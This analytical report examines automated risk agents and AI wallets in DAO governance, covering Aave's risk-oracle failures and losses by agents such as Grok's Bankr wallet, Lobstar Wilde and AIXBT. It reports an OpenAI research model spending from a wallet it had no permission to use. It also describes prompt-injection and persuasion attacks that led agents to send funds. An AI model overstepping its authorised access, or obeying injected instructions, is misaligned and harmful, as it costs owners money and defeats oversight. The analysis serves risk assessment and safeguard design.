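Here k is a growth rate, Δt is the elapsed time, and φ measures how far utilisation has moved from the target towards 100%. On 6 February utilisation reached 95.42%, which makes φ about 0.43, so the formula gives an increase for any positive k. The agent instead cut slope2 to 6.5% and left it there for 14 hours. It later raised slope2 to 9.75%, then let it fall below 8% again for more than four days.

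During that period, large withdrawals pushed utilisation to 99.85%. Slope2 was 6.73%, so borrowers could pay at most 9.18%, including a 2.45% charge that applies below the target. At the old slope2 of 20%, the maximum would have been 22.45%. The agent took 43 hours to respond to this second rise in utilisation.

Chaos Labs replied in the same discussion that it had lowered slope2 deliberately, because staking rewards had fallen and a sharp rise in rates could have forced many borrowers to sell at once. It said that 8% was a starting value it could adjust, and that updates were far apart because a rule barred very small changes. It added that depositors withdrew more than 600,000 ETH while borrowing fell by only about 340,000 ETH, and that there was no bad debt.

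This may have been good risk management, though we can't tell from the figures whether a higher rate would have worked better. The reply is less convincing as an account of what members had approved, because the original proposal described a value "always clamped within predefined limits" and a later post gave 8% as the minimum. Another participant asked Chaos Labs to publish the exact internal settings and explain each departure, since nobody could work them out from the blockchain.

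The limits themselves do not seem to have slowed the response, although LlamaRisk suspected that they had. They allowed steps of four points every eight hours, so the agent could have gone from 8% to 12% immediately and reached 20% within 16 hours, but its largest increase in the first episode was under two points. The contract permitted every change the agent made, including the cut, because it checked only the size and timing of each step. If members wanted a floor of 8%, they needed to put it in the agent contract, which can hold such rules.

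### 10 March 2026: a price cap below the market price

A more serious failure followed a few weeks later, on a new agent's first update. The agent managed a price cap for wstETH, a version of Lido's staking token that gains value against stETH as rewards accumulate. Aave prices wstETH by multiplying its exchange rate by the price of ether. If an attacker could inflate that rate, they could borrow far more than their collateral was worth and never repay. Aave guards against this with a component called CAPO, short for Correlated Asset Price Oracle, which limits how fast the rate may rise:

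cap = R + g × (t − t₀)

R is a past exchange rate, t₀ is the date of that rate, t is the present and g is the fastest growth allowed. Aave uses the actual rate or the cap, whichever is lower. The formula works only if wstETH traded at about R on t₀.

The stored value of R was 1.1572, and nobody had updated it for over a year. Chaos Labs' system wanted to replace it with 1.2282, the exchange rate of seven days earlier, and to set t₀ to the same day. That required an increase of 6.1%, but the contract allowed R to rise by only 3% every three days. The highest value it would accept was

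1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919

The system submitted 1.1919 and kept the date from seven days earlier, since no similar limit applied to the date. The two values no longer matched. Together they implied that wstETH had been worth 1.1919 stETH a week before, when it had been worth 1.2282. Seven days of permitted growth added only about 0.002, which produced a cap of 1.1939. The market rate was about 1.228, so Aave switched to the cap and undervalued wstETH:

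1 − 1.1939 / 1.228 ≈ 2.8%

With less rounding the fall was about 2.85%, the figure in *Post-Mortem*, which Chaos Labs published on the day.

An older date would have avoided the error. Chaos Labs put wstETH's growth at 0.06–0.08% a week, so the rate had probably passed 1.1919 about nine to twelve months earlier. With a date that far back, the formula would have allowed for many more weeks of growth and set the cap at roughly 1.27 to 1.29, safely above the market.

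A 2.85% error would not matter to most borrowers, but Aave's E-Mode lets people borrow unusually large amounts when their collateral and their debt are closely related, such as wstETH and ether. Aave measures the safety of a loan by its health factor, the value of the collateral, multiplied by the share that counts towards the loan, and divided by the debt. Liquidation becomes possible below 1. A borrower with a health factor of 1.02 was safe at the true price. After the update it was

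1.02 × 0.9715 ≈ 0.99

and anyone could liquidate the loan.

LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) reports that the agent received its authority on the morning of 10 March and made the faulty update about two hours later, at 11:46 UTC. Within about two minutes, automated traders carried out 47 liquidations. Chaos Labs confirmed at 13:13 that it had paused the oracles. The risk stewards restored the correct price at 15:54, just over four hours after the error and long after the liquidations had finished.

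Cooldowns can also delay corrections. The agent had just used its permitted change and would normally have had to wait three days for another. Even then, going from 1.1919 to the market rate would have required an increase of slightly more than 3%. People could correct the rate sooner through the manual steward, which had a separate limit of 5%. Without the manual steward, the limit that contributed to the wrong price could have kept that price in place for days.

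### What borrowers lost

The liquidations affected 34 accounts and about 10,938 wstETH. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) and Chaos Labs both put the volume at about $26 million. LlamaRisk reports that liquidators repaid $26.6 million of debt and took $27.6 million of collateral.

Borrowers lost much less than $26 million, because each liquidation also cancelled debt. In the largest one, a liquidator repaid about 2,220 ETH of debt and received 1,870 wstETH, worth roughly 2,298 ETH at the market rate, so the borrower lost about 78 ETH. LlamaRisk estimated the loss across all the accounts at $1.03 million, with about three-quarters from the wrong price and the rest from the 1% bonus that liquidators normally earn. *Post-Mortem* gives a total of about 499 ETH, nearly the same sum at that day's price.

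Part of the money, 141.5 ETH, was recovered quickly through an auction in which traders compete to place their transactions directly behind one that creates a chance to profit. Under the auction's rules, most of the proceeds from one such trade went to the address that had sent the faulty update. Chaos Labs proposed using the recovered ETH to compensate the borrowers, with up to 345 ETH more from the DAO's treasury.

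The next day TokenLogic proposed a full refund of 512.19 ETH, at a net cost to the treasury of 357.56 ETH, according to Rekt's anonymous article *Aave*. One delegate supported paying the borrowers at once but wanted the firm responsible to repay the DAO. Aave itself suffered no bad debt, as Chaos Labs repeatedly pointed out, but the borrowers had lost money through no fault of their own.

### Two accounts of the cause

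Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what was at fault. Chaos Labs first wrote that the incident did not reflect a design flaw in either CAPO or its own oracle, and called it a "configuration misalignment". In a second *Post-Mortem* post, it accepted responsibility as the operator and described a gap between its own system and Aave's contracts. It said the 3% limit had to suit many tokens, some of which grow faster than wstETH, and that the problem arose only because R was so old. With regular updates, a change of 6.1% would never have been necessary.

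That explanation is accurate, but it makes the failure look more unusual than it was. This was the agent's first update, so there had been no regular updates before it and the agent was going to start from an old value. Anyone testing the launch could have read the stored value and the 3% limit from the blockchain beforehand.

LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), a reply in the same discussion, argues that because the limit was fixed and public, the system that calculated the values should have produced a pair that would still match after the limit was applied. It adds that the error was fully reproducible. Running the update on a copy of the blockchain, or just checking whether the new cap was above the current exchange rate, would have exposed it.

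Rekt repeats a report that the system had calculated a similar mismatch about a month earlier, before the agent was connected and able to act on it. If the report is right, a trial run had already produced the error and nobody had compared the result with the market. Running an agent without authority for a few weeks can make a DAO much safer, but only if somebody checks what the agent would have done.

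LlamaRisk asked the DAO for a review of every live agent, private access to the tests behind them, and an independent study before each new agent received authority. The study would examine what happens if the agent makes the most extreme change its limits allow. This is a better way to choose a limit than picking a percentage that sounds small, since three per cent was enough to trigger liquidation for borrowers with a health factor of 1.02. The study would also have to consider settings together, because a permitted change to R was harmful only in combination with the new date.

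LlamaRisk also wanted to become a co-signer for the risk stewards. A second signature on manual changes would not have stopped this update, which reached Aave through the Agent Hub without one. A signature could have stopped it only if a person also had to approve the agent's changes in advance, which would have lost most of the speed. An automatic simulation would have kept the speed and, for an error this easy to define, would probably have been more reliable than a tired reviewer.

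Chaos Labs promised a check of that kind, which would reject any update that put the cap below the current exchange rate plus a margin for growth. It also promised to choose dates that matched the limited value of R and to refer unusually large corrections to people. It was more wary of a circuit breaker that would pause liquidations whenever the price fell abnormally, because the cap must be able to stay below the reported rate when an attacker has inflated that rate. The check on updates avoids this problem because it applies only when an agent changes the cap, so the cap can still limit an inflated rate afterwards.

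LlamaRisk had a commercial interest in criticising Chaos Labs. It had proposed an automated system of its own in LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Ethena USDe Risk Oracle and Automated Freeze Guardian* (2025), and in a 2026 request to renew its contract, it offered to take over all the departing provider's work. The list of planned projects, which Goverland reproduces, includes automated deposit limits and price caps. LlamaRisk's main claims about March are still sound, because Chaos Labs' own account confirms the values and the blockchain records the result. Its proposed remedies deserve more caution, because several would give LlamaRisk more authority. LlamaRisk had supported the Risk Agents framework in November 2025, after a private review with Chaos Labs.

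### The return to manual changes

Aave's automated changes stopped in April 2026 because Chaos Labs left, not because members voted to end them. *Chaos Labs Ends Partnership with Aave Amidst Risk Management Disagreements* (Miller, 2026) attributes the departure to differences over how to manage risk and whether the work was financially viable. BGD Labs' engagement ended the same month. LlamaRisk reported that the oracles had published nothing since 8 April and that it would ask the DAO to withdraw their access. That was a sensible precaution, because an inactive agent that still has access can start making changes again if somebody gains control of it.

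The two keys for manual changes passed to LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, the company that develops Aave, and both must sign each change. LlamaRisk recommends changes and Aave Labs reviews them, much as Chaos Labs and BGD Labs had done. LlamaRisk and Aave Labs now also handle the work that agents used to do, including price caps. They made their first change quickly, raising a deposit limit that was too low and needed urgent correction.

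For these settings, Aave had returned from bounded autonomy to prior approval, although two firms gave the approval rather than the members. The change also revealed a dependence on a supplier that had not been visible in the contracts. The DAO owned the Agent Hub and could remove any agent, but the supplier owned the software that generated the recommendations. When the supplier left, the hub had no recommendations to execute.

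*[ARFC] Aave Risk Framework*, which LlamaRisk proposed in June 2026, tries to avoid this by requiring the DAO to own its automation. The Defiant's *Aave Proposes Protocol-Wide Risk Framework After KelpDAO Exploit* links the proposal to an attack on another project whose token Aave accepted as collateral. The framework calls for two kinds of agent. One would freeze a token, blocking new deposits and borrowing, when it detected warning signs such as unbacked tokens. The other would lower deposit and borrowing caps as a token became riskier. Both could only tighten the rules, and people would have to approve any loosening.

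By 20 July 2026, TokenLogic was describing the Risk Framework as adopted. The same document reported that LlamaRisk and Aave Labs still operated the main risk steward by hand, with gradual automation planned. It also listed a steward that can freeze a token but not unfreeze it. It did not list the framework's automatic cap cuts among the stewards in operation. The DAO had therefore accepted a policy of automated protection, but there is no public sign that the new agents were running by then.

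People were still making the decisions later in the year. On 26 August, TokenLogic's *[Risk Stewards] August 2026* (2026) recommended a lower interest rate for ether on three networks. Aave had chosen the same type of setting on another market for its first automated agent in 2024. In November LlamaRisk proposed freezing three tokens that served as $538.6 million of collateral for loans, and the founder of one affected project asked for a separate vote, according to EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026). The freezes were part of a planned withdrawal, not an emergency, so there was time to debate them.

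### How small steps add up

Working by hand made the cooldowns more of a nuisance. LlamaRisk had lowered many deposit caps to just above current use, which limits the damage if a token fails. When demand grew, the stewards could raise a cap only once every 72 hours. *[ARFC] Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment*, also by LlamaRisk, proposed a cooldown of 36 hours for six settings: the supply and borrow caps and four parts of the interest-rate formula. Settings that directly affect existing loans would keep the longer wait.

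The status of this change is unclear. The discussion closed without a recorded vote. The Risk Framework contains the same 36-hour rule, and TokenLogic describes that framework as adopted, but TokenLogic's table of limits still listed 72 hours on 20 July, with 36 marked as pending. Most likely, the DAO had accepted the shorter cooldown as policy but had not yet changed the contract.

LlamaRisk argued that the proposal would not weaken any limit on the size of a change. That is true of each step. Over several steps, the effect of halving the cooldown is much larger than it sounds, because relative changes multiply. If a setting can grow by a share p at each step and the cooldown is d, then after a time T it can reach

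starting value × (1 + p)^(T/d)

The manual steward may double a supply or borrow cap with each change. Under the old 72-hour cooldown, it could do this four times in twelve days, raising a cap of 1,000 tokens to 16,000. The new 36-hour cooldown allows eight doublings in the same period, which would raise the cap to 256,000. These figures assume the steward must wait one cooldown before the first change. If it can make that change immediately, the final caps are twice as large.

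| Setting | Largest step and cooldown | Largest total change in 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| Caps, automated agents until April 2026 | 30% every 72 hours | 2.9-fold increase |
| Caps, manual steward | 100% every 72 hours | 16-fold increase |
| Caps, manual steward as proposed | 100% every 36 hours | 256-fold increase |
| Slope2, automated agent on the Core market | 4 points every 8 hours | 144 percentage points |
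| Share of collateral that people can borrow, manual steward | 0.5 points every 72 hours | 2 percentage points |

Repeated absolute steps add up rather than compound, but they can still change a parameter a lot if the cooldown is short. The agent that moved slope2 too little in February could have raised it by 12 points a day.

The contract is supposed to protect the DAO when the signers are careless or somebody has stolen their keys, but in those cases it would permit all eight doublings, which together raise a cap 256-fold. This is unlikely to happen by accident while two firms must sign every step, and a large cap causes no loss until somebody fills it, for example by depositing counterfeit tokens and borrowing real ones. The automated agents had a tighter limit, which made sense because nobody reviewed each step. Under the Risk Framework, agents could not raise caps at all.

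The simplest remedy is to limit the total increase as well as each step. For instance, the stewards could be allowed to raise a cap to no more than three times the level members last approved, with a new vote required to go higher. The stewards could then respond to sudden demand within 36 hours but could not multiply the cap indefinitely. Aave already has such a ceiling for its own stablecoin, GHO. A steward can change each part of GHO's interest formula by up to five percentage points a day, but the resulting borrowing rate cannot exceed 25% a year.

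## Agents that spend or govern with no human approval

Aave's agents acted without approval, but a contract limited each step and members could remove the agents. With full autonomy, an agent could send the $50,000 grant, or a much larger sum, and no person would approve, veto or review the payment first. Many agents described as autonomous are under more human control than that word implies.

### Three tests of autonomy

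In the strictest form of full autonomy, no person has the agent's key, can change its instructions or model, or can switch it off. Anyone with a copy of the key can spend the money too. Someone who can add "pay this team" to the instructions controls the payment without needing the key. Someone who can only switch the agent off can't choose where the money goes, but can prevent a payment by acting before the agent does.

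AIXBT, a language-model agent that comments on crypto markets, fails the test about instructions because its operators could send it instructions through a dashboard. A person also oversaw the account, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*, which calls the agent "supposedly autonomous". AIXBT probably fails the test about keys as well, because OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) reports that its operators changed keys after a theft.

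Bankr, a service that trades and sends crypto tokens in response to written requests, creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with it. These included the wallet that appeared in 2026 to belong to Grok, the network's chatbot. Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, as Bankr's developer explained in CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

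Even the technical literature uses "autonomous" loosely. Algithami presents an agent that rebalances an investment portfolio as an example of autonomous signing, but in the sample log the owner approves the trade on a phone before it goes through. The agent holds one of three key shares, and two shares must sign.

Designers often make agents fail the off-switch test on purpose by including a kill switch. Algithami considers an immediately accessible one non-negotiable for any agent that signs alone, and says it must work without waiting for a vote or for people in other time zones to wake up. An agent with such a switch can still spend without review, because a payment goes out unless somebody uses the switch first. However, the person with the switch can end the agent's independence at any time.

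Few agents, if any, govern with full autonomy. Shen and colleagues found ten projects that describe agents as participants in governance, including a venture fund led by an agent and a company with an agent as "CEO". Excluding Internet Computer, a general-purpose blockchain, these projects' tokens were worth $50 million, about 0.3% of the value of all the projects classified. The descriptions are the projects' own, and members can't tell from a title such as "CEO" who holds the keys.

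Small payments without human approval are more common. Shen and colleagues counted 432,913 payments on one network through x402, a standard that lets software pay for online services. The payments totalled only $130,171, and the median was about a tenth of a cent. Most of the money moved on a single day, when the same dollars seem to have passed through a series of wallets. The number of payments per month fell from 240,098 in March 2026 to 1,098 in August. The count leaves out other networks and some payments on this one, but it suggests that people have mostly let agents pay alone where a mistake costs almost nothing.

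### Why a DAO might want no human in the way

An agent can act at any hour. If a treasury needs signatures from four of seven people, and each has an independent 30% chance of answering within an hour at three in the morning, the chance that at least four answer in time is about one in eight. An agent could withdraw the treasury's money from a failing lending service within seconds, before other depositors have emptied it.

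This is a strong argument for automatic action, but it doesn't require unlimited authority. An agent that is only allowed to withdraw the DAO's deposits to the DAO's treasury can carry out the same rescue without being able to send money to anyone else. An agent can also malfunction at any hour, and if nobody can switch it off, it may keep going until the money runs out.

Removing the signers also removes the people an attacker could bribe or threaten, and an agent has no use for a bribe. Signers have families and debts, some are publicly named, and in the example above an attacker needs only four of them.

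An agent that acts without human approval still depends on the people who train its model, supply its data and run the computer it works on. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) points out that a few organisations now train most of the large models that other systems build on, because training costs billions of dollars. If a DAO replaces seven signers, four of whom had to agree, with one hosted model, an attacker may need to corrupt only one person instead of four. That person could be an employee who can edit the agent's instructions, and whose name the DAO's members may not know.

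An attacker can also try to persuade the agent. Repeated attempts are much less risky against an agent than against a human signer, who may report a corrupt offer. Algithami proposes a safety test in which fewer than 1% of attacks of each kind may succeed. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

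In an early example, the Freysa contest of November 2024, the organisers gave a language-model agent a prize fund and told it never to release the money. Players paid a fee for each message they sent to try to get it to do so. The first 481 messages failed, and the next one won about $47,000. Current models are much harder to fool, but a single successful attack can still release the money.

Another attraction is that an agent can apply the same criteria to all 200 applications, while a human committee may favour its friends or judge more harshly late in the day. The members can publish the criteria, and a rejected applicant can check whether the agent treated others the same way.

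A language model's answer can vary between runs or with small changes in wording. The rules can also change without a vote if a provider updates or withdraws the model. Bankr's developer said an earlier version of its agent ignored replies from Grok, to stop one model from passing harmful instructions to another, but that this protection was missing after a rewrite. A DAO can avoid unplanned updates by running its own fixed copy of a model, though this also preserves the model's weaknesses. If the agent overrates a certain kind of application, it will do so every time, and applicants will learn to write that kind.

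One argument for removing human approval is that it lets a DAO commit to payments its members can't later cancel. Suppose a DAO promises its maintenance team $50,000 every six months for three years, and the team turns down other work because of it. A year later, the token's price has halved and members would like to keep the money. If an agent controls the payments and nobody can overrule it, the team can rely on the promise. If members could cancel whenever they liked, they might have to pay more for the same work.

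An ordinary smart contract can do this without AI by releasing a fixed sum on fixed dates. The DAO needs an agent only if payment depends on a judgement, such as whether the work was good. Members are then committed to every judgement the agent makes over three years, including the mistaken ones. If the aim is to prevent a *quiet* reversal, the DAO could require a large majority and 60 days' public notice to cancel the payments. The team would then have a good deal of security, and members could still stop paying it if it turned out to be fraudulent.

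### What a proof can establish

If control passes to whoever hosts the model, members will want evidence that the host is running the program they agreed on. Xia and colleagues compare three ways to provide this evidence. The methods differ in whom members have to trust, how much computing they need and how ready they are for use.

**Secure hardware.** The agent runs inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor described earlier. The processor signs a statement that includes a hash of the program it loaded, and a contract can refuse any payment that lacks a valid statement. This adds fairly little computing, so it can work with large models. Members have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's security. According to Shen and colleagues, developers have combined Eliza, a widely used framework for building agents, with secure hardware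 from the company Phala.

With **fraud proofs**, the host publishes the agent's result, and anyone can repeat the calculation and challenge the result during a waiting period. If nobody objects, the result stands. This requires at least one honest person to rerun the model, and the wait removes much of the speed that was a reason for using an agent. The process resembles optimistic approval, but a challenger can object only that the host calculated the result wrongly, not that it was unwise.

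The host can produce a **cryptographic proof** that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the host or a chip maker. Producing it takes far more computing than running the model, which makes the method hard to use with large language models.

None of these methods shows that a decision was good. Suppose the agent approves the $50,000 grant because the application contains false invoices, or because a passage in it manipulates the model into approving it. The proof would still be valid, since the right model processed the application and produced that answer.

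A dishonest host may be able to manipulate the agent's decisions without altering its program. It could withhold a rival team's application, so that the agent chooses from an incomplete list. It could also run the agent repeatedly and publish only the answer it likes. If the agent approves a certain bad grant in 5% of runs, a host that runs it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one approval with a valid proof. To prevent both kinds of manipulation, the DAO has to fix the list of inputs and the source of randomness beforehand, and accept only one run per application.

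Proving that a program will always behave well is a different and harder task. Xia and colleagues note that people can formally verify a rule-based bot, meaning they can prove mathematically that it follows its specification. Current proof systems cannot do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which each generation of agents can handle a wider range of tasks but is harder to verify. Even for the rule-based bot, the proof does not show that the specification is sound, so a verified bot can still follow a bad rule.

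### A treasury run by agents that check one another

A proof cannot show whether a decision is good, so a DAO without human reviewers needs another way to judge decisions. Algithami describes a treasury in which other agents do this. Five strategy agents look for investments and compete on their results. Seven risk agents examine each proposal and vote on it, with money at stake. One execution agent carries out the proposals that pass. A smart contract keeps the list of agents, holds their stakes, counts the votes and blocks execution until a quorum has approved.

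In the example, a strategy agent proposes to put 500 ETH into a pool on the trading service GMX. It submits a structured statement of the aim and its constraints instead of a finished transaction. A risk agent simulates the investment and finds that the price would move by only 0.2% against the DAO and that the contracts have no critical faults. It rates the economic risk medium and the technical risk low, and votes to approve. Other risk agents also vote, and once the contract records that the proposal has passed, the execution agent sends the transaction.

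The execution agent's lack of discretion is probably the best feature of the design. Nobody gains anything by persuading it, because the contract blocks it from executing a proposal that hasn't passed. A short script could do the same job, and would be cheaper and easier to verify than a language model.

The strategy agents earn performance fees, which can encourage gambling. If an agent receives 10% of any profit and bears none of the losses, an investment with an even chance of gaining or losing $1 million earns the agent $50,000 on average and costs the DAO the same amount. Reputation also matters in this design, since an agent with a bad record may lose business, but most of the protection has to come from the risk agents.

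The agents' stakes are supposed to keep them honest. Algithami has the contract take a stake for "provable misconduct" in one passage and for negligence in another. A contract can detect misconduct such as voting twice, but it can't tell whether an agent that approved a losing investment was careless or unlucky. Somebody has to decide that. If members decide, humans are still reviewing the agents' work, but only after the money has gone. If more agents decide, someone has to check those agents too.

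The stakes also have to be large. The example gives neither a quorum nor a stake size, so suppose four of the seven risk agents must approve and each has staked 50 ETH. Four operators who conspired to steal the 500 ETH would lose 200 ETH in stakes and profit by 300 ETH. To make the theft unprofitable, each stake would have to exceed 125 ETH, so the seven stakes would total more than 875 ETH to protect a 500 ETH investment.

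#### When the checkers share a model

Several risk agents, like several human reviewers, give more protection than one only if they miss different harmful proposals. Suppose a proposal passes when four of seven agents approve it, and each agent wrongly approves 20% of harmful proposals. About 3% of harmful proposals pass if the agents' mistakes are independent, and 20% pass if they all make the same mistakes.

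A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose each agent still misses 20% of harmful proposals, but all of them miss the same 10% because they share a model or a price feed, and their other errors are independent. About 10% of harmful proposals would then pass, three times the rate for fully independent agents. Even with a hundred risk agents, the 10% that they all miss would still pass.

In a survey, Algithami calls failures that affect the agent, its safety rules and its signing system at once the most dangerous kind, and recommends using a variety of agents with independent operators. Algithami also lists the risks of many agents using similar decision rules or tools as an open problem. Variety is hard to achieve because only a few organisations train leading models, so two risk agents with different names and owners may query the same provider.

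Public registries don't show whether agents have different owners. Shen and colleagues studied ERC-8004, a standard under which anyone can register an agent's identity on a blockchain. On the Avalanche network, 54 addresses had registered an average of 33.5 agents each. On BNB Chain, nearly 265,000 addresses had registered about 1.2 each, a pattern that Shen and colleagues consider consistent with people creating many wallets to collect free tokens. Seven registered risk agents could therefore belong to one person, even if each was registered from a different address.

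The tests of autonomy apply to the contract too. Whoever can add risk agents to the list could add enough of their own to approve anything, and whoever can lower the quorum could make two votes sufficient. The example doesn't specify who has these powers. If the members keep them, they can still replace the agents, but if nobody has them, the DAO cannot remove a risk agent that has stopped working.

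Agents like these could probably replace human approval as a check for faults that software can define precisely, such as a wrong recipient or an unexpected change in permissions, and they might well do better than people. Human reviewers in the experiments described earlier missed about half of the errors, and one delegate often decides a vote alone, so the standard to beat isn't very high. For judgements about whether a grant or an investment is wise, the case for replacing people depends on independence that nobody has demonstrated. A person may be slow and inattentive but is unlikely to share a language model's particular weaknesses, unless that person just reads the model's summary.

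The design appears in a chapter on architectures "in practice", but Algithami only describes it. The log is a sample, and the survey names no DAO that has built the system. No results show how often the risk agents would reject a bad investment, or whether the strategy agents would learn to write proposals that the risk agents approve.

### Money that agents have lost

The best-documented losses come from individual language-model agents with their own wallets. The sums are smaller than most DAO treasuries, but the losses show what goes wrong when an agent can spend without anyone's approval. The last three columns of the table are inferences about what each safeguard would have done.

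| Case | Amount | Main cause | Human approval | A delay | A spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's wallet on Bankr, May 2026 | $155,000–200,000 in tokens, of which 80% came back | Persuasion | Would have stopped it | Only if somebody was watching the wallet | Would have capped the loss, if outsiders couldn't raise the limit |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | $250,000–442,000 on paper | Plain error | Would very likely have stopped it | Would probably have stopped it | Would have capped the loss, if it covered every token |
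| AIXBT, March 2025 | 55.5 ETH, about $106,000 | Stolen access | Would have stopped it, if given outside the dashboard | Would probably have stopped it, if an alarm worked outside the dashboard | Would have capped the loss, if the dashboard couldn't change it |
| Freysa contest, November 2024 | About $47,000 | Persuasion, as the rules intended | Would have stopped it | Would have allowed a veto | Would have capped the prize |

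#### Grok's wallet

On 4 May 2026 an attacker disguised a payment instruction in a request to Grok and got Grok to publish the instruction in its reply. Bankr's agent treated the reply as a command and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) attributes the loss to how the AI systems interpreted the text, not to a flaw in a smart contract. Nobody stole a key, and each system did something it was built to do. The loss came from letting one model's public text authorise another to spend.

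Shortly before the theft, the attacker had reportedly sent the wallet a membership token, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. CryptoSlate found that this token expanded what the wallet could transfer. A spending limit offers little protection if an outsider can raise it by sending a token. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have blocked the payment, and Bankr's documentation already described such lists.

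A delay might have helped less than expected, because Bankr had created the wallet automatically and it isn't clear that anyone at xAI, the company behind Grok, was monitoring it. Bankr's developer later said that 80% of the money had been returned. This recovery depended on the attacker's cooperation. The developer planned to discuss the remaining sum, roughly $31,000 to $40,000, with holders of the token.

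#### Lobstar Wilde

On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, a software developer, gave the agent Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 and told it to turn this into $1 million, ForkLog reports. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and directed fees to its wallet. Soon afterwards a user told a sad story and asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The agent was mistaken about its own balance and sent its entire holding of the new token, about 5% of the supply.

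SolanaFloor's *ai agent accidentally gifts entire 441 k memecoin holdings* reports Pash's account that the agent lost its memory of earlier conversations when its session restarted. It still had the information that it bought tokens and gave them to people, but not that it already owned 52 million of them. It bought a few more, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it. Other observers suspected a misplaced decimal point. The agent gave tokens because of the user's story, but under either explanation the amount was a mistake.

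The size of the loss is uncertain because the token had a thin market. ForkLog values the gift at about $250,000, while Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) puts it at $441,788 and reports that the recipient sold part of it for only about $40,000. By either estimate, the agent gave away several times what Pash had entrusted to it. A limit on SOL alone would not have prevented the loss, because the agent gave away LOBSTAR tokens that strangers had sent to the wallet. Software could also have rejected any gift worth more than the amount requested.

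#### AIXBT

The attacker in the AIXBT case used the controls meant for the agent's operators. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the attacker entered the dashboard at 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025 and queued two fraudulent instructions, which led the agent to transfer 55.5 ETH. The overseer said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". That distinction seems fair, because the instructions came through a channel the agent was supposed to obey, so a better model might not have helped.

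A one-day delay would have given the overseer time to wake up and cancel, but only if the intruder didn't also control the way to cancel. Approval would also have needed a channel outside the intruder's control, because the intruder could have pressed a confirmation button on the dashboard.

#### What the cases leave out

The cause of a breach isn't always as clear as in the Grok incident. In the same month, attackers reached 14 wallets on Bankr, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026). Bankr told users to replace their keys, cancel spending permissions and check their devices for malware, advice that covers several possible causes. It also promised to reimburse them. Users could hope for reimbursement because a company was responsible for the agent. They would have nobody to ask if no person or organisation were responsible for it.

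These cases can't provide a failure rate, because incident databases record agents that lose money and nobody has counted the wallets that worked without trouble. None of the agents is known to have passed all three tests of autonomy, so the cases show the risks of unreviewed spending but not the risks of an agent that nobody can correct. Systems that don't use language models can cause similar losses. In March 2026, Aave's conventional system set a wrong price that cost borrowers about $1 million.

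Safeguards on an agent's own wallet also work only if the agent uses that wallet. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 an internal research model at OpenAI spent tokens from a funded wallet it had no permission to use. The model had been assigned to update a crypto trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network, but had failed to get free ones. The tokens it spent had little real value, but a spending limit or co-signer on the agent's own wallet would not have applied. A DAO that limits what its agent can spend also has to prevent the agent from accessing the keys to any other wallet.

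## Which actions need approval when speed matters

A DAO doesn't need a single arrangement for everything an agent does. For each kind of action, members can estimate what human approval saves and what it costs. Prior approval pays when

p × q × L > (1 − p) × c × D + r

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, q is the chance that review stops a harmful action, and L is the loss if nobody stops it. On the right, c is the hourly cost of delaying a good action, D is the delay in hours, and r is the cost of the review itself.

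Without review, the DAO loses p × L on average. Review prevents a share q of that loss, which gives the left side. The DAO pays r for every action it reviews. Delay costs it another c × D only when the action is good, which has a probability of 1 − p.

### Two cases with illustrative numbers

Suppose an agent plans to move $1 million out of the treasury and, separately, to adjust an interest rate that no longer fits the market. All the inputs below are assumptions.

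| | Treasury transfer | Routine setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Chance that review stops it (q) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Loss (L) | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Hourly cost of delay (c) | $20 | $200 |
| Delay (D) | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| Cost of review (r) | $500 | $500 |
| **Benefit of approval** | **$6,000** | **$75** |
| **Cost of approval** | **about $1,450** | **about $14,830** |
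| Approval pays if p is above | 0.24% | 51% |
| Approval pays if L is above | $242,000 | $9.9 million |

Each of the last two rows changes one input and keeps the others fixed. Approval for the transfer would still be worthwhile if members had overestimated its risk by a factor of four. Approval for the setting would be worthwhile only if about half of the agent's changes were harmful, or if a harmful change cost nearly 200 times as much as assumed.

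Human approval wouldn't be worthwhile for changes to the setting even if reviewers were faster, because a review costs $500 and saves only $75. An automatic check that costs $1 and adds no delay would be worthwhile even if it caught only 30% of bad changes.

The same calculation can compare forms of approval. The $50,000 grant has a 1% chance of harm, and delay costs $5 an hour. A full 16-day member vote that uses $1,000 of delegates' time and stops 60% of bad grants would save an expected $300, at a total cost of about $2,900. A co-signer who costs $50, answers within four hours and stops half of bad grants would save an expected $250, at a total cost of about $70. On these numbers, the grant needs a co-signer but not a vote, unless members value having a say for its own sake.

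### What the calculation leaves out

If reviewers wrongly refuse 6% of good transfers, as people did in Yan's experiment, the expected cost of requiring approval rises by about 6% of what a wrongful refusal costs the DAO. Requiring approval for the $1 million transfer would still save money unless each wrongful refusal cost more than about $77,000.

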